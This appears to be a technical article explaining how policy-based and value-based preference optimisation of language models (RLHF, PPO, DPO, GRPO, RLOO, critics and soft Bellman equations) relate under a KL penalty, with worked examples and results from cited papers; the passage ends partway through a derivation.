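# Value-based and policy-based preference optimisation of language models, and how they are related

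## Background: preference training as a reinforcement-learning problem

Preference optimisation trains a language model on judgements about which of its responses are better. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and accounts for much of the difference between a raw text predictor and a usable assistant. The two broad approaches both come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions to collect reward. Policy-based methods directly adjust the model's probabilities so that good responses become more likely. Value-based methods learn to score how good each response or next word is, and derive the probabilities from those scores. The two approaches are closely related when training also penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, because the best probabilities and the best values then determine each other.

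### From text prediction to preferences

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one and appends it, and the computation starts again, until a special token marks the end. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product of token probabilities:

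$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model viewed as a policy, which assigns a probability to each possible next step, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before token $t$.

Pretraining alone makes a poor assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how two models respond to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B starts with the right name, then goes off topic to senators, executive orders and calendar facts. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained further after pretraining, gives only the name and the dates of office.

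The classic recipe for turning the first kind of model into the second has three steps and follows *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Developers first fine-tune the model on example answers, so that it answers questions at all (supervised fine-tuning). They then collect human comparisons between responses and use them to fit a reward model, which scores any response with a single number. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. According to Lambert, the paper used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the last step, a tiny amount of data compared with pretraining. The fine-tuned model from the first step usually serves as the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the language model should not move too far from it during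 the last step.

In each comparison, a labeller sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. Some interfaces also let the labeller record how much better it is. Anthropic's early interface used an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with no option for a tie, but the researchers reduced each answer to a win or loss before training on it. Labellers can also rank several responses at once, and a ranking of $K$ responses yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs.

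Preference training uses comparisons rather than model answers written by experts, mostly because it is much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. However, a comparison carries little information. Both responses may be wrong, so the preferred one is not necessarily correct. Labellers also have biases, such as a preference for longer answers, that the trained model can pick up. Many current datasets replace the human labeller with another language model, which has similar biases.

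### The Bradley–Terry model

To turn wins and losses into scores, one needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and makes the probability of preferring one response a logistic function of the difference in rewards:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

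Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If their rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward response has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 3, it has a 95% chance. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change any prediction. Preference data therefore cannot determine the absolute level of reward for a prompt, and several later results make use of this freedom.

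The model simplifies human preferences by placing all responses to a prompt on a single scale. If people usually prefer A to B and B to C, it therefore predicts that they prefer A to C by an even wider margin. Real groups of people can break that pattern, so some methods drop the assumption. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation that often works well.

Fitting the reward model is ordinary maximum likelihood. Developers usually take a copy of the fine-tuned language model and add a small output layer that reads a single number off the last token. They then minimise, over pairs of a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$,

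$$\mathcal{L}(r)=-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Preference pairs that the model orders incorrectly contribute a lot to the update, compared with almost nothing from pairs it already orders correctly by a wide margin. Training usually takes one pass over the data, since further passes tend to overfit.

### The objective, and why it has a penalty

With a reward in hand, the obvious plan is to train the policy to make the expected reward as large as possible. The standard objective subtracts a penalty from it:

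$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It is the average of the log-ratio $\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It equals zero when the two policies agree and grows as $\pi$ concentrates on responses to which the reference policy assigns low probability. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the training objective penalises this divergence.

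There are two practical reasons to keep the trained model close to the reference model. First, a reward model only approximates human judgement. It is fitted to a limited set of responses, and its scores become unreliable for text unlike anything in that set. Unrestrained training will push the model towards such text, so its scores keep rising while its responses get worse (over-optimisation). Second, unrestrained training can damage the many abilities the reference model already has that are not scored during this stage.

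To see how the penalty works, suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0, and the reference policy picks each half the time. With $\beta=1$, the reference policy itself scores 0.5. Always answering A gets the full reward of 1, but the divergence is $\ln 2\approx0.69$, so the net score is only 0.31. The best policy picks A about 73% of the time, for a net score of 0.62. With $\beta=0.1$, the best policy picks A more than 99.99% of the time. The optimal policy under the penalty is therefore the reference policy shifted towards better answers, and it still sometimes gives the worse one. The next section derives the exact formula for this shift.

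### States, actions and values

Lambert introduces the vocabulary of reinforcement learning with a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F. The *state* is the thermostat's current situation, here the temperature (and, in what follows, the time left). The *action* is to switch the heater on or off. The *reward* is 1 for a minute that ends within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the rule for choosing the action given the state, for example "on below 70, off otherwise".

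Suppose the room is at 66° with five minutes to go, and it warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. Under the rule above, the temperature goes to 67°, 68°, 69°, 70° and back to 69°, and the thermostat collects four points. This total is the *return*, the sum of rewards from now on.

- The *value function* $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under a given policy. Here it is 4.
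- The *Q-function* $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ first and following the policy from then on. Switching on gives 4. Switching off sends the room to 65 before it recovers, and gives 2.
- The *advantage* is $Q(s,a)-V(s)$, how much better an action is than what the policy achieves on average. For switching off it is −2. If the thermostat instead tosses a coin in the first minute and behaves sensibly afterwards, $V$ drops to 3 and the advantages become +1 for on and −1 for off. A language model is more like this second thermostat, because it samples its actions.
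- *Bootstrapping* is the updating of one estimate from another. Say an algorithm currently guesses that 66° with five minutes left is worth 3, and that 67° with four minutes left is worth 4. It switches the heater on, collects no reward, and finds the room at 67°. It need not wait for the end: zero now plus 4 later makes 4, so it moves the first guess up towards 4.

Bootstrapping relies on the Bellman equation, which requires the current value to equal the immediate reward plus the value of what follows. The difference between the two sides, here 1, is the temporal-difference error. The alternative is to play out all five minutes and use the actual return, which is unbiased but noisy when actions or outcomes are random. Bootstrapping gives steadier targets and allows learning from incomplete episodes, but any error in the later estimate carries over to the earlier one.

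For a language model, *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) defines the state as the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action as the next token. Transitions are deterministic, since the next state is the current text with the new token appended. The preference reward normally arrives only with the last token, and it is not discounted. One can also treat the whole response as a single action. The later sections use soft values, which are versions of $V$ and $Q$ that also subtract future KL penalties.

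### Policy-based, value-based and actor-critic methods

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*, a survey, divide the field along the line drawn at the start. Policy-based methods work on the policy's parameters $\theta$, the weights of the network. The basic step, the policy gradient, samples an action and moves the parameters according to how well it turned out:

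$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\;A(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Training raises the probability of an action if its advantage $A$ is positive and lowers it if $A$ is negative. REINFORCE, the oldest policy-gradient algorithm, estimates the advantage as the observed return minus a baseline, such as an average of recent rewards.

Value-based methods fit $V$ or $Q$ and read the policy off the result. The textbook case is Q-learning, which after each step nudges its estimate towards a bootstrapped target:

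$$Q(s,a)\;\leftarrow\;Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the state that followed, $\alpha$ is a step size, and the policy is to take the action with the highest $Q$. The target uses the best next action regardless of which action the system took, so Q-learning can learn off-policy, from experience from any source. The plain policy gradient is on-policy, meaning it needs responses produced by the current model. This difference matters for language models because generating new responses takes a lot of computation, while stored responses are plentiful.

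Actor-critic methods train a policy (the actor) by policy gradient, using advantages computed from a value function (the critic) that they learn at the same time. The critic is usually fitted partly by bootstrapping. These methods still count as policy-based on the definition used here, because the critic only improves the training signal and the policy is not derived from it.

### PPO and DPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the actor-critic algorithm that made preference training famous. It takes a set of prompts and four models: the policy, the frozen reference policy, the reward model and a value network, which is a language model with a numerical output. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO subtracts a KL penalty at each token. The value network predicts the remaining return at every token, which gives each token its own advantage. PPO then updates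 the value network, and updates the policy with a clipped policy gradient. Clipping means that a token stops contributing to the gradient once an update has made it substantially more or less likely than when the response was sampled, in the direction given by the sign of its advantage. This limits each step, whereas the KL penalty limits the total distance from the starting model. Lambert notes that many runs take only one gradient step per batch, in which case clipping never applies and, of the two, only the KL penalty has an effect.

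Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs far less machinery. What goes in is a fixed file of prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response, plus the policy and the frozen reference. There is no separate reward model and no value network, and, as *Large Language Models* (2026) points out in a plain-language overview, the model generates no fresh answers during training. DPO minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\ell_\theta(x,y_c)-\beta\,\ell_\theta(x,y_r)\big),\qquad \ell_\theta(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

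which is the reward-model loss again, with $\beta$ times the log-ratio $\ell_\theta$ standing where the reward stood. Each update widens the gap between the log-ratio of the chosen response and that of the rejected one. What comes out is, again, a policy. Its training signal acts on the policy's probabilities, so DPO is a policy-based method, although a later section reads the same network as a Q-function.

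### Where the reward comes from, and what people use now

The objective has the same form wherever $r$ comes from. In mathematics and programming, a short program can replace the reward model. It compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the generated code against unit tests, and returns 1 or 0. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The Bradley–Terry model is then not used, unless one builds preference pairs from a correct and an incorrect answer. The policies, values and Bellman equations in the later sections are the same in both cases.

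Developers sometimes drop the KL penalty when a checker replaces the reward model. A checker is harder to exploit, so there is less need to keep the policy close to the reference model. Lambert lists several reasoning models whose developers removed the KL term, including Magistral and Skywork OR-1. Removing it sets $\beta$ to zero, but the links between policy and value covered in this report require $\beta>0$, so they describe such runs only loosely.

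Policy-based methods dominate in practice. *WildTrace* (2026) describes current recipes as typically combining supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) widely used for the reinforcement learning. GRPO is roughly PPO without the value network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average, so every token in a response gets the same advantage. *Relax* (2026), a paper on training infrastructure, says the value network is dropped to save memory and computation. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) adds that a checker often returns a verdict only on a complete answer, so a value network has little to learn from before then. By late 2026, Lambert was also reporting that on-policy distillation, in which specialised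 teacher models grade the text that a student model generates, was spreading.

Purely value-based training remains rare. Liu and colleagues attribute this to there being too many possible outputs to learn a value for each. This objection is strong if an action is a whole response, but much weaker if an action is a single token, because a language model already computes one number for every token in its vocabulary at each step, and a Q-function over tokens needs exactly that many.

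## One action per response or one action per token

A response can be treated as one action or as a series of actions, one per token. Both formulations have the same objective, and therefore the same best policy, if later rewards count as much as earlier ones. For whole responses, this policy has a short formula from which DPO follows. The two formulations offer different training signals, and researchers still disagree about whether estimating the value at every token is worth the extra computation.

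### Two formulations, one objective

The contextual bandit formulation takes its name from slot machines. A player sees a situation, pulls one lever and collects one payout. Here the prompt $x$ is the situation, the whole response $y$ is the lever, and the reward $r(x,y)$ is the payout. For a given prompt, the objective from the previous section is

$$J_{\text{bandit}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

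The token-level formulation is a Markov decision process, a chain of choices in which the current state contains everything relevant to what follows. With $s_t=(x,y_{<t})$ for the text so far, each token $y_t$ earns a reward $r_t$, and the penalty applies at every state:

$$J_{\text{token}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[r_t-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

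Usually $r_t$ is zero until the last token, which earns $r(x,y)$, so the reward terms of the two objectives agree. To compare the penalties, recall that the probability of a response is a product of token probabilities. Its log-ratio is then a sum:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

Now average both sides over responses drawn from $\pi$. The left side becomes the KL divergence between the two distributions over whole responses. On the right, hold the text before token $t$ fixed and average the $t$-th term over the next token, which gives the KL divergence at state $s_t$. Hence

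$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)$$

This is the chain rule for KL divergence. It makes $J_{\text{bandit}}$ and $J_{\text{token}}$ equal for every policy, and not only for the best one.

### The best policy over whole responses

The bandit objective has an exact solution. Since $r=\beta\log e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can go inside the logarithm of the penalty:

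$$J(\pi)=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator is never negative, but it does not sum to 1 over responses. Dividing it by its own sum $Z(x)$ turns it into a policy:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Substituting $Z(x)\,\pi^*(y\mid x)$ for the denominator gives

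$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$. A KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum and its score is $\beta\log Z(x)$. Any other policy scores lower by $\beta$ times its KL divergence from $\pi^*$.

The formula does not remove the need for training, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses, and there are too many to enumerate. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{250}$ possible responses of 50 tokens.

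### A two-token example

Suppose every response has two tokens, each either a or b. The reference policy picks each token with probability one half, and $\beta=1$. The rewards are 2 for aa, 0 for ab, and 1 for both ba and bb. Then $Z=(e^2+1+e+e)/4=3.456$ and $\log Z=1.240$.

| Response | Reward | $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | $\pi^*$ | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 2 | 0.25 | 0.534 | 0.760 |
| ab | 0 | 0.25 | 0.072 | −1.240 |
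| ba | 1 | 0.25 | 0.197 | −0.240 |
| bb | 1 | 0.25 | 0.197 | −0.240 |

The optimal policy has an average reward of 1.462 and a penalty of 0.222. The difference, 1.240, equals $\log Z$. On the same measure, the reference policy scores 1, and a policy that always answers aa scores $2-\log 4=0.614$.

The chain rule holds in this example. Under $\pi^*$ the first token is a with probability 0.607. After a, the second token is a with probability 0.881, and after b both tokens remain equally likely. The divergence at the first token is 0.023. At the second token it is 0.328 after a and zero after b, so it averages $0.607\times0.328=0.199$. Adding 0.023 and 0.199 gives 0.222, the penalty on whole responses.

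### From the optimum to DPO

Taking logarithms in the formula for $\pi^*$ and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log Z(x)+\beta\big[\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

(In Rafailov and colleagues, the exponent of the first formula lacks the division by $\beta$, and the second formula ends in $-Z(x)$. Both are misprints.)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$, the only quantity we cannot compute, is the same for both responses, so it cancels. We can then write the probability of each human choice in terms of the optimal policy alone. Replacing the unknown $\pi^*$ with a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ and maximising the likelihood of the recorded choices gives the DPO loss from the previous section.

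In the example, the log-ratios of aa and ba differ by $0.760-(-0.240)=1$, which is the difference between their rewards, so labellers should prefer aa 73% of the time. The log-ratio of ba is negative even though its reward is positive, because the reward is less than $\log Z$. The derivation does not involve individual tokens.

### PPO as a hybrid

PPO mixes the two formulations. Its reward model scores the whole response, while its value network and policy update work token by token. Rafailov and colleagues call this an "interesting contradiction". PPO gives each token a KL penalty, $-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}$, as its reward and adds the reward model's score $r(x,y)$ at the last token. GRPO instead keeps the KL penalty as a separate term in its loss (*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, 2026).

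The chain rule removes any conflict between the objectives. The choice still matters for estimating the gradient, which one can write as

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(G_t-b_t\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$$

where $G_t$ is the sum of rewards from token $t$ onwards and $b_t$ is a baseline. Any baseline that does not depend on the token $y_t$ leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of the possible next tokens always sum to 1:

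$$\sum_{a}\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)=\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)=0$$

A bandit method uses one baseline for the whole response, such as the average reward for that prompt. A token-level method can use $V(s_t)$, which changes as the response develops. Both give the correct gradient on average, but their estimates differ in how noisy they are.

PPO usually goes a step further and bootstraps, through generalised advantage estimation (GAE). With $\delta_t=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$, the advantage is

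$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge0}\lambda^{l}\,\delta_{t+l}$$

The parameter $\lambda$ ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving a problem until it makes a fatal error at token 300, and the value network estimates these chances correctly. The final reward is 0. A bandit baseline of 0.8 gives every token an advantage of −0.8. With $\lambda=1$, which involves no bootstrapping, tokens up to and including the error get −0.8 and later ones get 0. With $\lambda=0$, only the error itself gets −0.8. Token-level values are attractive because they can single out the error in this way, but with $\lambda<1$ a mistaken value network makes the gradient wrong on average, not merely noisy.

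### The case for whole responses

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) argues that preference training does not need token-level values. The reward arrives only for a complete response, and adding a chosen token to a text always gives the same result, so training can treat the whole response as one action. The paper also argues that a fine-tuned language model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens, which keeps gradients fairly steady, so reducing their noise further is not worth the added bias.

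Their preferred method is REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO). It samples $k$ responses to a prompt and compares each reward with the average of the others:

$$A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R_j$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward minus the KL penalty for response $i$. The baseline leaves out the response's own reward, so it does not depend on that response's tokens.

Ahmadian and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B to write summaries, and both Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues. GPT-4 then compared the outputs with reference answers. The win rates, in per cent, were:

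| Method | Baseline | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, $k=4$ | Other responses to the prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| REINFORCE | Moving average of all rewards | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | Learned value per token, $\lambda=1$ | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | Learned value per token | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | None | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

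The fairest comparison of the two formulations is between REINFORCE and the vanilla policy gradient, because both use one response per prompt and neither bootstraps. REINFORCE scored higher by 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points, so the learned token-level baseline did not help. PPO's much larger deficit is weaker evidence. Its responses on the Llama dialogues averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO, which suggests that this PPO run had gone wrong in some more basic way. In a separate experiment, the reward fell steadily as the researchers lowered $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.95, 0.5 and 0, which supports the point about bias. These results are all for short responses, where there is little credit to distribute among tokens.

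GRPO, which became popular through the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, uses nearly the same baseline, except that its group average includes the response's own reward. It also divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, show that including the response's own reward only rescales the result. For a group of $K$ responses,

$$R_i-\bar R=\frac{K-1}{K}\Big(R_i-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R_j\Big)$$

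The division by the standard deviation has more effect, because it gives extra weight to prompts whose rewards vary little. If one response in four is correct, that response gets an advantage of 1.73, whereas a correct response in an evenly split group gets 1. The Dr. GRPO variant omits the division. In every version, the model learns nothing from a group whose responses all earn the same reward.

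Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) object in *Bringing Value Models Back* that group baselines in effect reduce text generation to a contextual bandit, and that more is lost as responses get longer.

### The case for token-level values

If group baselines win only because value networks are bad, then more accurate value estimates should reverse the result. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) tested this by replacing PPO's value network with direct measurements and leaving everything else unchanged. A language model can restart from any partial text, so the researchers sampled nine continuations from the start of each reasoning step and averaged their rewards. On two sets of mathematics problems, with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, VinePPO beat PPO, GRPO and RLOO. Despite the extra sampling, it reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time with the small model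 and about two thirds with the large one.

They also examined PPO's value network. Given five possible next steps, it picked the best one barely more often than chance for most of training. Yet it explained 70–90% of the variance in final rewards, which usually counts as a good fit.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, offer a way to reconcile the two findings. They found that value networks learn to tell good responses from bad ones but remain nearly flat within a response, even where the true chance of success jumps. Part of their explanation is that, with one final reward $R$ and $\lambda=1$, every token has the same training target. For predictions $v_1,\dots,v_T$ with mean $\bar v$, the loss then splits in two:

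$$\frac1T\sum_{t}(v_t-R)^2=(\bar v-R)^2+\frac1T\sum_t(v_t-\bar v)^2$$

The second term penalises any variation in the predicted values within a response. With enough data, the total loss is still lowest at the true values, so flat predictions are not optimal. But a network usually sees only one continuation of each text, and neighbouring tokens produce almost identical updates, so it learns flat predictions easily and has trouble unlearning them. Computing the loss at only three well-separated tokens per response cut the squared error of the predicted values by 36% at 30% of the way through the response, 11% at 60% and 21% at 90%. It also improved the trained policies.

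Long reasoning exposes a cruder failure. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found that ordinary PPO made a 32-billion-parameter model's answers shrink, and that it scored only 5.6% on AIME, a hard mathematics competition. They traced this to two standard settings:

- **Starting the value network from the reward model.** A reward model gives low scores to unfinished text. As the text grows the predicted value rises, so early tokens seem to have large advantages and the policy learns to stop early. Training the value network on responses from a fixed policy beforehand prevents this.
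- **Using $\lambda=0.95$ for the value network's targets.** The final reward fades by a factor of $0.95^{100}\approx0.006$ over 100 tokens, so early tokens hardly feel it. Yuan and colleagues set $\lambda=1$ for these targets and kept 0.95 for the policy's advantages.

With both repairs and 8,000 tokens of context, PPO scored 41.9%, against 35.8% for GRPO. Using some bootstrapping in the policy's advantages raised PPO's score from 29.4% ($\lambda=1$) to 41.9% ($\lambda=0.99$). Ahmadian and colleagues found the opposite on short responses.

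*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), by largely the same team, made further changes, including a $\lambda$ that moves closer to 1 for longer responses. Its model scored 60 on AIME 2024, compared with 50 for DAPO, a refined form of GRPO, and 47 for DeepSeek's GRPO-trained model. Part of this lead comes from an extra imitation loss on correct answers rather than from the value network, since the model scored 54 without that loss. Preparing the value network in advance mattered far more, as the model scored only 11 without that step.

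### When a value network pays

Making the value network larger does not seem to help. Shan and colleagues trained networks with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of a fixed policy and found similar errors at every size. They argue that judging a half-finished solution can take more sequential computation than a single pass through a network allows. They instead used a critic that writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10, and it trained better policies than both ordinary critics and group baselines. *Start Classifying* (2026) proposes a change that needs less computation, which is to train the critic by classification instead of by regression on a single number. This method beat PPO and DAPO on mathematics, tool use and search.

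Venkatraman and colleagues improved the critic by giving it information hidden from the policy, such as the correct answer or the other responses in the group. This does not bias the gradient, because the information does not depend on the token under evaluation. In their tests with 4-billion-parameter models, an ordinary critic beat the group mean on a mixture of reasoning puzzles, came slightly behind it on predicting program outputs, and did clearly worse on Sudoku. The informed critic beat the ordinary one on all of these tasks, and beat the group mean wherever they compared the two. Another of their methods starts from the leave-one-out average and shifts weight to the critic as the critic's predictions improve.

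The broadest comparison so far is by Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, who ran PPO and GRPO more than 1,200 times, 96 of them with language models. They measure how closely an estimated gradient points in the right direction, using the cosine of the angle between it and the true gradient. For a batch of $B$ responses this is approximately

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

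where $\nu$ measures the noise and $c$ is the cosine that the method would reach with unlimited data. Bootstrapping from an imperfect critic tends to lower both numbers. Larger batches remove the noise but cannot raise $c$, so PPO should lead with small batches and GRPO should catch up with large ones.

The experimental results are largely consistent with this. In mathematics, the best version of PPO led by 1.9–2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16, and GRPO led or tied with batches of 1,024 and above. For agents on long tasks in a computer terminal, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048. PPO with batches of 128 matched GRPO with batches of 512 using about a quarter of the computation (91 against 342 GPU-hours). At 2,048, GRPO needed 18–29% less computation than PPO. Wei and colleagues pretrained their critics and gave them reference answers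 or grading tests, so an ordinary critic would probably do worse. The terminal experiments also used a single training run per setting. Still, the pattern fits the earlier disagreement. Token-level values help little when answers are short and samples are plentiful, but they help more on long tasks where each sample takes a lot of computation.

### Where the formulations part

The two objectives are equal only when there is no discounting. A discount factor $\gamma<1$ multiplies the reward and the penalty at token $t$ by $\gamma^{t-1}$, so the weighted sum of token penalties is no longer a KL divergence between whole responses. In the two-token example with $\gamma=0.5$, the best policy answers aa with probability 0.488 instead of 0.534. The log-ratios of aa and ba then differ by 0.78, although their rewards still differ by 1, so DPO's formula would recover the wrong reward. Language-model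 training normally uses $\gamma=1$. The $\lambda$ of GAE also reduces the weight of distant rewards, but it changes only the gradient estimate, not the objective.

When rewards arrive within a response, the token-level and bandit objectives are still equal as long as the bandit reward is the sum of the token rewards, but a token-level method has more information to learn from. If a checker marks each step of a proof, a token-level method can credit each step with the marks that follow it, whereas a bandit method receives only the total. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) describes variants of GRPO that use the rewards still to come from each token or step. These variants are still group-based, but they no longer treat the whole response as one action. Ahmadian and colleagues list intermediate rewards among the cases they did not study.

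The two formulations differ more deeply in conversations and tool use, because the model no longer writes all of the text. Suppose that in the two-token example a tool supplies the second token and picks a or b at random. Starting with a now earns 2 or 0, an average of 1, and starting with b always earns 1. Since the averages are equal, the best policy is to choose each first token half the time. Applying the bandit formula to the whole exchange would make the probability of starting with a 0.607. The formula raises the probability of every high-reward exchange, even when the reward came from the tool's random choice, as if the model could influence the tool. The token-level formulation avoids this by averaging over the tool's possible replies, using the soft Bellman equations of the next section.

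Tool replies also complicate value estimation. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) skip the tool's tokens when they compute advantages, and link the last token of one model action directly to the first token of the next. They use a critic and a single attempt per prompt, partly because a group of attempts has to wait for its slowest member, which may take hundreds of turns, and partly because a live environment often allows only one attempt. With the same batch size and safeguard against outdated samples, their method scored 74.8% against GRPO's 70.8% on the BeyondAIME mathematics test, where the model could run Python code. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, it scored 29.8% against 27.0%. The developers of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, used the method in its training.

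## How the KL penalty links the policy to value functions

The formula for the best policy over whole responses contains a sum over every possible response, which is infeasible to compute. The token-level formulation breaks that sum into smaller ones, each over the vocabulary at a single step. The soft value at each step is β times the logarithm of that step's sum. Under the best policy, β times a token's log-ratio equals its soft advantage, which is its Q-value minus the soft value.

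### Working back from the last token

For any policy $\pi$, the soft value of an unfinished text is the expected reward still to come, minus the KL penalties still to come:

$$V^{\pi}(s_t)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\sum_{k=t}^{T}\Big[r_k-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_k)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_k)\big)\Big],\qquad Q^{\pi}(s_t,a)=r(s_t,a)+V^{\pi}(s_{t+1})$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is the text with token $a$ appended. The Q-function leaves out the penalty at $s_t$. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, define it this way because that penalty depends on the policy's whole distribution at $s_t$, not on which token it draws. Averaging $Q^\pi$ over tokens drawn from the policy and subtracting that penalty gives $V^\pi$.

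We find the best policy by working backwards from the last token. Choosing that token is the bandit problem of the previous section, with the vocabulary in place of the set of responses. The best score, β times the logarithm of the normalising sum, is the optimal value $V^*$ of the text before that token.

Now go back one token. Each candidate earns its own reward and leads to a text whose best score is already known, so its worth is $Q^*=r+V^*$. The choice is another one-token bandit problem, with $Q^*$ where the reward stood. Repeating the step all the way to the prompt gives the soft Bellman equations, with $V^*=0$ once the response is complete:

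$$Q^*(s_t,a)=r(s_t,a)+V^*(s_{t+1})$$

$$V^*(s_t)=\beta\log\sum_{a}\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s_t)\,e^{Q^*(s_t,a)/\beta}$$

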